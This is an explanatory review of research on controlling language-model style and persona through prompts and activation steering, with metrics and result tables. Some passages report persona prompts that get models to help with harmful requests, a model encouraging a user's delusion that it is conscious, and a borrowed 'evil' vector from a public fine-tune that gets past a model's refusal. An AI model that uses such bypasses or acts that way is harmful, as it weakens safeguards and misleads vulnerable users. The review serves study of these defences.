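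*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) describes a model that plans its text as a list of numbers before writing it. A classifier can steer the plan instead of the individual tokens. Steering the plan balanced control and fluency better than DExperts did for both sentiment and toxicity. The sentiment test used separate classifiers for steering and grading. A developer can't simply add this method to an existing chatbot, because the model must have the planning component.

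The experiments on SConE, TRACE and GUARD all used models with about two billion weights or fewer. Larger models may be easier to control if more of their ordinary output already has the desired attribute. But they may also be harder for an HMM to imitate, which would make TRACE's forecasts less accurate. Yidou-Weng and colleagues extended TRACE to Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-weight model that writes captions for images. TRACE reduced the model's maximum toxicity score from 0.249 to 0.188, a much smaller relative reduction than for GPT-2.

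## Experiments with written instructions

A prompt is the easiest form of control to apply because it needs no verifier or access to the model's probabilities, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. In experiments, instructions usually move an attribute in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They can also change other attributes or lose their effect in a long conversation.

### How a prompt controls an attribute

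A prompt gives the model more text to condition on. If s is the system prompt and u is the user's message, the model draws its reply x from the distribution

p(x | s, u)

"Be polite" makes polite wording more likely because the model has learned from its training what kind of reply follows such a request.

A developer can name the attribute, show it in sample replies or describe a character who has it. Examples can convey things that are hard to describe, such as a blogger's style, but a model may copy from them, as Gemini did with the Amazon reviews. A persona description affects many attributes at once, and the model has to infer which ones matter.

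None of these methods guarantees its result, because no step in the calculation checks the reply. The distribution of replies to a prompt containing "be polite" may also differ from the exact conditional distribution for politeness, just as the prompted stories in the GUARD experiment did not match their target.

A prompt has no numerical strength setting. A developer can double the strength of a steering vector by multiplying it by two, but can adjust an instruction only by changing its wording, for instance from "slightly formal" to "very formal". Writing "formality: 70 out of 100" doesn't solve the problem, because the model has no fixed scale for formality.

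Instructions control some attributes much better than others. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports scores for prompting on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over nine models. Scores are high only if a reply both shows the attribute and stays relevant. Prompting scored 99.2 for formality and 98.2 for seriousness, but 83.9 for humour and 41.5 for informality. The instructions may have contributed little to the two highest scores, since chatbots tend to be formal and serious anyway.

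### Texts and goals as points in a space

Measuring one attribute at a time doesn't show what else an instruction changed. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scores each text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, so that the text becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The user's goal is another point in the same space.

Suppose the attributes are reading difficulty and formality. A text starts at (0.3, 0.5), and the user asks for a version at (0.6, 0.5), which is harder to read but equally formal. The model's version is at (0.5, 0.7). It is harder to read, but not by enough, and it is more formal, which the user didn't want.

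The steering error is the distance from the result to the goal:

√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The model fell 0.1 short of a change of 0.3, so its miscalibration is 0.33. Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total distance the text moved:

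0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

Orthogonality is 0 if the text moves only along the requested line and 1 if it moves only at right angles to it. A value of 0.71 means the text moved at 45 degrees to that line.

The main experiment used four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, social media posts, novels and television synopses and set 32 goals for each, which gave 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes. They spread the goals evenly, so rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

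A template turned each goal into a prompt, such as a request to make a text longer, more formal and less varied in its language. The template added "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The researchers grouped goals and results into the same bands before scoring them, so that the vagueness of these words didn't lower the models' scores.

### How far the models missed

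Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing attribute levels at random gave 0.770, so the model followed the instructions to some extent. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved in a direction at least 46 degrees from the one requested.

Larger models were better calibrated in how much they changed. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly decreased with size. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

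Many side effects came from attributes that changed together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. It did worse on requests that went against this tendency, with a median error of 0.535 when one attribute had to rise and the other fall, compared with 0.404 when both had to move in the same direction.

Chang and colleagues tried to improve the prompts for the eight-billion-weight model by telling it to leave everything else unchanged, asking it to explain its edits first, or listing specific edits such as combining short sentences. Listing edits and dropping the warning against other changes reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, perhaps because the warning had made the model too cautious. Some prompts reduced side effects slightly, but none came close to removing them.

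Best-of-N worked better. With four attempts per request, the same small model had a median error of 0.404, below the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely did. Further gains required many more attempts, since each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

### Training on the steering error

If good rewrites are possible but rare, training might make them common. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Outputs with a smaller steering error earned a higher reward. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The table shows average results for 1,024 requests on new texts. These results are not comparable with the earlier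 figures because the task was easier.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

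Training on the full error beat choosing the best of 128 attempts by a wide margin, even though the trained model made only one attempt per request. Nearly all of the improvement was in miscalibration. Average orthogonality rose slightly, but the original model's average was misleadingly low because it copied the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which produces no side effects and which the trained model never did.

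The last two rows show why the reward has to cover both parts of the error. The model trained only to avoid side effects nearly eliminated them, but on average its error on the requested change was larger than the change itself.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes. Before training, side effects were worse when the attributes had to move in opposite directions (average orthogonality 0.330) than in the same direction (0.216). After training, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.322. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap closed mainly because side effects increased on the same-direction requests, so it is weak evidence of better control.

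### What scoring by formula leaves out

Chang and colleagues scored all four attributes in this study with formulas. They measured reading difficulty by Flesch-Kincaid grade. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. They chose formulas so that a verifier's errors would not be mistaken for the model's, but their method would also work with trained verifiers.

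The drawback of measuring side effects with formulas is that some of the effects may not be noticeable to readers. In one case, the trained model had to make a news story less formal without changing its reading difficulty. It added chatty filler and replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. This counts as a side effect in the study, although many readers would find the chatty version no harder to read.

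To check their formulas, the researchers asked a small model to judge which of two versions was more formal, harder to read and so on. The judge agreed with the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on formality and reading difficulty, and 67% on variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that models struggle to meet several measurable targets at once, but only indirect evidence about semantic attributes.

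### Two instructed attributes at once

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, used a model judge to study attributes that no formula can measure. They chose three pairs that a user might want to adjust separately: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. Three models with 11 to 14 billion weights wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data. The prompts specified each attribute at one of five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (maximum).

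GPT-4.1 compared the resulting texts in pairs and ranked them by how strongly they showed the attribute. Labroo and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the requested and the judged order. This correlation is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the averages for stories. The first number in each cell is for a prompt that requested one attribute, and the second is for a prompt that also requested a fixed level of the other attribute.

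| Attribute ranked | Other attribute | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | Humour | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness | Clarity | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

Adding a second attribute weakened control in every row. Control of clarity weakened most, and in arguments Llama could not control clarity even when it was the only attribute in the prompt. Formality and assertiveness interfered with each other much less in stories, where neither correlation fell by more than 0.06 for Gemma or Qwen. The paper's title overstates the problem for Qwen, the best of the three models, which could vary humour almost as well with persuasiveness in the prompt as without it.

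Even a correlation of 1 would show only that the texts were in the right order, not that the levels work as a strength setting. Levels 1 and 2 could be nearly identical while level 3 was far funnier than either.

### Side effects of a single style word

An instruction to use one style can also affect other styles. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 style words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "expert" and "empathetic". They tested each word on eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A judge compared each styled reply with a neutral reply of similar length and decided which showed a given style more strongly. If the instruction had no effect on that style, the styled reply would win 50% of the time.

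Words that named a style generally strengthened that style, but they also shifted the win rates for other styles by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Useful-sounding styles such as "expert", "professional" and "informative" tended to rise together, as did sociable ones such as "friendly", "polite" and "empathetic".

Conflicts arose mostly between these two groups. Cho and colleagues ranked the shifts that went against what the two words' similarity in meaning would suggest. In everyday conversation, the top-ranked shift for six of the eight models was that "friendly" made replies less professional. This shift did not rank first for Llama 3.1 but was still clear, as the friendly reply was judged more professional in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. In task-related conversations, the top-ranked shift for four models was that "professional" made replies less friendly.

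Gemma's friendly replies added reassurance, good wishes and words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", which made them warmer but less restrained. Some of the interference may therefore come from what the words mean to people, not from a defect in the models.

Instructing a model to be helpful made its replies more outgoing in everyday conversation, but instructing it to be outgoing made them less helpful. A developer who has tested how one trait affects another can't assume that the effect is the same in reverse.

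The obvious remedy is to ask for both styles, as in "Please be friendly but professional." Across 16 combinations of model and type of conversation, such prompts moved the affected style by an average of 28.5 points in the desired direction but weakened the original style by 13.5 points. The amount of weakening varied. Llama's win rate for curiosity fell from 87% to 67% when it had to be informative as well, while Gemma became more efficient without seeming any less expert.

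Win rates measure how often the judge noticed a difference, not how large the difference was. A barely noticeable loss of professionalism could produce a low win rate if it occurred in most replies. The study also covers only the first reply in each conversation.

### Persona descriptions and numerical profiles

More precise instructions might help if a persona description leaves too much to the model's interpretation. In *PILOT*, Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) replaced the description with a profile of scores from 0 to 100 for features such as analytical thinking, pronoun use and sentence complexity. A language model derived the profiles from persona descriptions and sample texts. Three other models then responded to 210 writing requests for each of 25 personas, using the description, the profile or both.

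The researchers grouped similar responses into clusters. For Llama 3.3, the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and well separated, rose from 0.098 with descriptions to 0.237 with profiles. The clusters also matched the writing requests more closely with profiles. Profiles produced shorter texts and fewer stock phrases in which the model announced its persona. Linguists who rated 588 responses found no significant difference in quality.

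These results show greater consistency but not better control of persona. Persona purity, which measures how far each cluster consists of texts from a single persona, stayed below 0.20 in every condition, so the texts were grouped mainly by what the model had to write rather than by persona. Cisar and colleagues also based their measures of steerability on clusters, not on whether a text with a target of 70 for analytical thinking scored about 70. The numbers made the instructions more detailed, but the study gives no evidence that they worked as a scale.

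### How instructed personas fade

A persona must also last beyond the first reply. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to the system prompt receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

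In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers paused each conversation at ten points to ask test questions about personality, knowledge, general tasks and safety.

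The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and their style and consistency suffered more when the user made ordinary requests. The models' answers became more like those they gave without a persona, rather than erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41%. The personas faded less in larger models, but the fading was measurable even in the largest. The conversations fitted easily within the length of text each model could process, so the models still had access to the instructions.

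Fading also removed some of the persona's side effects. At first, models playing a character were more likely than usual to answer harmful requests. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, initially described how to hurt someone but refused the same request after 102 rounds. A product whose persona fades can therefore become safer but stop doing what it was designed to do, such as a tutor that starts giving answers instead of asking questions.

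The topic of a conversation can also move a model away from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' activations and found that this happened most in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing.

Personas still fade in newer models as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, the models played a student with symptoms of ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four model judges rated the latest messages for 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54.

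Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder, each of which the model saw only while writing its next reply:

| Reminder | Average final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| The full persona description again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
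| A new instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover both reminders at fixed intervals and reminders that the software sent only after the score had changed by a set amount. The two schedules worked about equally well. For a persona with milder symptoms, the two-sentence reminder had no significant effect.

The tailored instructions succeeded partly because of how the test was designed. Another model wrote them using the judges' ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so the student may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more convincing character. Some of the original decline may also be natural, because a person who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again. The same four models acted as students and judges, and the study included no human ratings to test either possibility.

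## Experiments that change internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, without written instructions. The software can add a steering vector at every token, so the effect doesn't depend on how much attention a system prompt still receives after many turns. In experiments, steering works well for some attributes and poorly for others, and strong steering makes the text incoherent.

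### How to make a steering vector

Researchers usually add the vector to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries a token's representation from one layer to the next. Each layer reads the list and adds its own output. To make a vector, researchers collect texts with and without an attribute, run the model on them, average the activations of each group at one layer and subtract:

v = (average with the attribute) − (average without it)

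During generation, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two warm replies have activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two neutral replies to the same questions have (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The steering vector is (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). If a new reply has activations of (2, 2), steering at a strength of 0.5 changes them to (3.5, 2.5). A strength of −0.5 changes them to (0.5, 1.5), which should make the reply colder.

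The warm and neutral replies should answer the same questions so that the subject matter cancels out. If the warm replies were all about bereavement and the neutral ones about software, the vector would also point towards bereavement.

A real steering vector has thousands of numbers, but computing it takes few examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For most of 36 behaviours, the vector computed from 150 pairs of examples had a similarity above 0.95 to the one computed from 500 pairs.

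Researchers developed the method in 2023 and 2024. According to *The Assistant Axis*, Turner and colleagues first used the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to control sentiment and topic. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged over many contrasting prompts, an approach now called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from the activations could influence whether a model refused requests. CAA remains a standard baseline for newer methods.

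### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *Persona Vectors*, a procedure that starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, malice or hallucination (making up facts). *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The procedure uses five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to avoid the trait. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 replies. The software averages the activations over the tokens of each reply, then takes the difference between the average for the replies meant to show the trait and the average for those meant to avoid it.

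The vector can also be used to measure how far a reply's activations lie in the direction of the trait, by projecting the activations onto it. In the two-number example, the vector (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16, so the projection of (2, 2) is (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 3.16, or about 2.5. Steering raises it to about 4.1. A developer can track this number during a conversation or compare it before and after fine-tuning. According to *The Assistant Axis*, *Persona Vectors* showed that such measurements can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning.

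Developers can also use projections to screen training data. If the replies in a dataset lie much further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own replies to the same prompts, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. This screen might catch examples that look harmless to a reader, but its accuracy depends on how well the vector represents sycophancy.

Researchers can suppress a trait after training by subtracting its vector from the model's activations while the model generates text. They have to check the replies themselves to see whether this worked, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that a vector can change a model's self-report without changing its behaviour.

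### Adding the vector during training

Developers can also use a persona vector to keep fine-tuning from changing a model's character. This method, called preventative steering, adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during training and removes it afterwards.

Fine-tuning on sycophantic examples can make those examples more likely by making the model sycophantic. Suppose this would move the activations from (2, 2) to (5, 3). If the software adds the vector (3, 1) during training, the activations are already at (5, 3), so the weights don't need to change to produce that shift. When the software removes the vector after training, the activations return to (2, 2). Real training is less exact, but the same reasoning applies.

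The method also takes little compute. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which added a fixed vector after the 20th of a model's 28 layers, training on 4,681 examples of malicious replies took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the method with steering after training. They trained a seven-billion-weight model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 rephrasings of each. Training on new facts is much like training on invented ones, so it can also teach the model to make things up. Both kinds of steering brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100, but they preserved different amounts of the new knowledge.

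| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| After training, no steering | 93% |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% |
| Vector added during training | 79% |

Subtracting the vector afterwards also substantially lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. In a separate test on harmless medical data, preventative steering had almost no effect on the score.

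A stable knowledge score does not rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated replies while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Hallucination data, strength 0 → 3 | Sycophancy data, strength 0 → 3 |
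|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, so they did not reflect these shifts. The hallucination data had weakened refusals, and the large improvements partly reversed that damage. The small changes for sycophancy depended on the test. For the largest model, the HarmBench figure stayed at 48%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

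Preventative steering was also much less effective against hallucination here than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. Even at a strength of 3, the three models scored 70% or more for hallucination. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on facts. The weaker effect here could be because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, or because they trained on deliberately false replies.

Steering can also help teach a model a trait. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors to vary a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. This training shapes behaviour, so the model doesn't need steering later.

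### The Assistant Axis

Developers often want to preserve a chatbot's ordinary character rather than give it a new one. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. The researchers used versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 with 27 to 70 billion weights.

Researchers had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role. They averaged the activations to get vectors for the roles. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation over its default replies minus the average of the vectors for the roles it played fully.

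The researchers also calculated the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. The Assistant Axis therefore reflects a major difference among the roles, even though the researchers defined it by a simple subtraction.

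Steering along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their default identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical prose.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away from the Assistant, and practical questions moved it back. After Qwen had agreed to play a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions led it to refuse the next harmful request half the time. By contrast, personas set up by a system prompt fade gradually.

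Models far from the Assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon persona gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, the researchers developed activation capping. It changes the activations only if their position on the axis falls below a minimum τ:

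h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and h · v is the position along it. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 3, activations of (1, 4) become (3, 4), while activations of (5, 4) stay the same. The researchers set τ near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested capping on prompts that ask a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

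Replays of individual conversations suggest how capping could help users. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it gave a measured answer and did not encourage the delusion. Another language model wrote many of the user's messages in these experiments, so studies with real users would be better evidence.

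### Which traits respond to steering

Most studies of persona vectors cover only a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two models, at steering strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. The paper called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with steering. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. An intractable trait started low and barely moved, or the model gave no usable examples of it.

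| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole rose the most in both models, and impoliteness, sycophancy and hallucination were also highly steerable in at least one of them. Patience, empathy and resourcefulness were already strong, which partly explains the pattern, because a trait that starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can't rise by more than 5 points. The study did not systematically test negative strengths, so it provides little evidence on whether a developer could remove a natural trait.

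The number of steerable traits in the general group differed widely between the models, so a developer can't assume that a trait that is steerable in one model will be steerable in another. One weakness of the scores is that the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models under test, although its scores followed similar trends to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to make a vector for the trait "evil". Zeng and colleagues therefore took a vector from a public fine-tuned version that did write them, and added it to the original model. The average score of the replies then reached as high as 61.6, with wide variation. Some replies still ended in refusal after the model's written reasoning returned to its safety policy. A refusal to supply examples is therefore a weak barrier to harmful steering when a model's weights are public.

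### Loss of coherence and a narrower target

Even when a trait responds well, a developer can change it only so much before the text becomes incoherent. Izawa and colleagues scored coherence from 0 to 100 while they amplified or suppressed six traits in two models with seven or eight billion weights. Coherence fell sharply at high strengths, and sooner for amplification than for suppression. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5%, even when the text had become incoherent. Perplexity didn't predict the loss of coherence either, so a developer who checks only these two measures could miss it.

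Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene, because it mixes persona with other information, such as facts and places. They looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, parallel units within a layer that each combine information from earlier tokens differently. They extracted a vector for each head and calculated how much it contributed to the persona vector for its layer. In each model, three heads in a single layer contributed strongly to all six traits.

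Steering only those heads usually preserved coherence better. For humour in Qwen2.5, it could reach an average trait score of 60.7 while keeping coherence at 80 or above, compared with 17.8 for the usual intervention in the residual stream. Of five targets, the three heads gave the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of trait and direction for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The exceptions for Llama were amplifying malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

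The researchers also switched off high-contribution heads in Qwen while using a system prompt to elicit a trait. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. This is good evidence that the heads help produce the persona rather than merely reflect it. In two larger models, high-contribution heads were spread over several layers, so a developer may have to steer more of them.

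### Combining several vectors

Most products need more than one attribute, but adding the vectors for several attributes together often doesn't produce the sum of their effects. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at a strength of 2.5. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one trait dominated in 67. In the other 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering for each trait alone.

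All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs of two steerable traits. Pairs that included a natural trait never failed in this way, perhaps because the model shows such a trait even without the vector. The steering strength may also have contributed, since two vectors at full strength disturb the activations more than one does. Lower strengths might have prevented some of the failures.

In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) tailored explanations to groups such as game developers and philosophers. They extracted typical attributes from answers in 11 online communities. For each attribute, they subtracted the activations for a negated sentence, such as "You do NOT include code snippets", from those for the positive version. They then combined the resulting vectors in a weighted average, which limits the total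 disturbance, and gave more weight to attributes more typical of the group. This method tailored explanations significantly better than prompting or ordinary steering, and largely preserved factual accuracy. Nine experts from three of the groups took part in the evaluation.

Fixed weights suit a fixed audience. Safety is different because each request carries its own mix of risks, such as a request that involves both fraud and a breach of privacy. CAM-Steer, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, chooses the weights for each prompt:

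1. For each of seven harm categories, it compares the activations at the end of the prompt with the averages for safe and unsafe examples, and converts the difference to a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the categories' safety directions in proportion to their scores. A privacy risk of 0.8 counts twice as much as a fraud risk of 0.4.
3. It rotates the activations towards the combined direction, by a larger angle if the risk is higher. If every score is zero, it changes nothing.

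Rotating an activation vector preserves its length, while adding another vector to it usually changes its length. For example, adding (3, 1) to (3, 4) gives (6, 5), which increases the length from 5 to about 7.8.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that did not lead to an unsafe reply, according to a model judge. SafeSteer, an earlier method, had the advantage of being given the correct harm category.

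| Method | Llama 3.1, seven harm categories | Qwen3, several harms per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.4% | 83.3% |
| CAA | 87.1% | 81.7% |
| SafeSteer | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| CAM-Steer | 92.7% | 88.9% |

CAM-Steer's lead on Llama is substantial, but on Qwen it handled only 10 more of the 628 prompts safely than SafeSteer did. CAA also did well on Llama, but the model refused harmless requests more often. On the safe prompts from XSTest, CAA scored 85%, compared with 96% for CAM-Steer.

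Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. On Llama, replacing rotation with addition lowered the score from 92.7% to 83.6%, while using only the direction for the highest-risk category lowered it to 90.6%. Using rotation instead of addition therefore mattered more than combining several directions.

### When a vector fails

Average results can hide many individual failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether steering Llama 2 with CAA shifted its preference towards answers that matched a given behaviour. They used 36 sets of questions about behaviours and attitudes, and each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't.

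Steering shifted the preference the wrong way for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% the direction of the effect is no better than chance. A vector can still have a positive average effect if its shifts in the right direction are larger than those in the wrong direction.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers made vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven kinds worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

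Success depended on how similar the differences in activations were across pairs of training examples. Each pair gives one difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. If they give (5, 0) and (−3, 2), the average is (1, 1). The second difference has a cosine similarity of −0.20 to this average, so the steering vector points slightly away from that pair's difference.

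Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. Steering also worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers formed separate groups along the vector. Developers can calculate both measures from the examples they used to make the vector, before they generate any steered text. Poor agreement is a reason to choose another method, but vectors with good agreement still need testing, because these results come from one older model and from multiple-choice answers, which are much simpler than a conversation.

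Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. If so, more examples won't help, because they only make the estimate of that direction more precise.

### The dispute over linearity

Steering vectors make intuitive sense under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations. In the stronger form of the hypothesis, more of a concept is also represented by a longer vector in the same direction, and a combination of concepts by the sum of their vectors.

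There is good evidence that activations have some linear structure. Adding a vector to them changes sentiment, humour and many other attributes in the intended direction. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, can often detect a concept, as they did for unsafe requests on XSTest. The Assistant Axis also came from a simple subtraction, and moving activations along it changed how models behaved.

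In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both of the stronger claims. Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations, repeatedly adjusting each vector to make the desired outputs more likely. A KL penalty discouraged changing the model's outputs too much.

One experiment produced a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered the model for a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Changing the strength changed the task instead of giving more or less of the same behaviour, so strength did not measure the amount of one concept.

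In the other experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward a third task unrelated to either. Zeng and colleagues had already found pairs of vectors that weakened each other, but that interference might come from excessive steering strength. Hewitt's result more directly challenges the idea that adding vectors combines their meanings.

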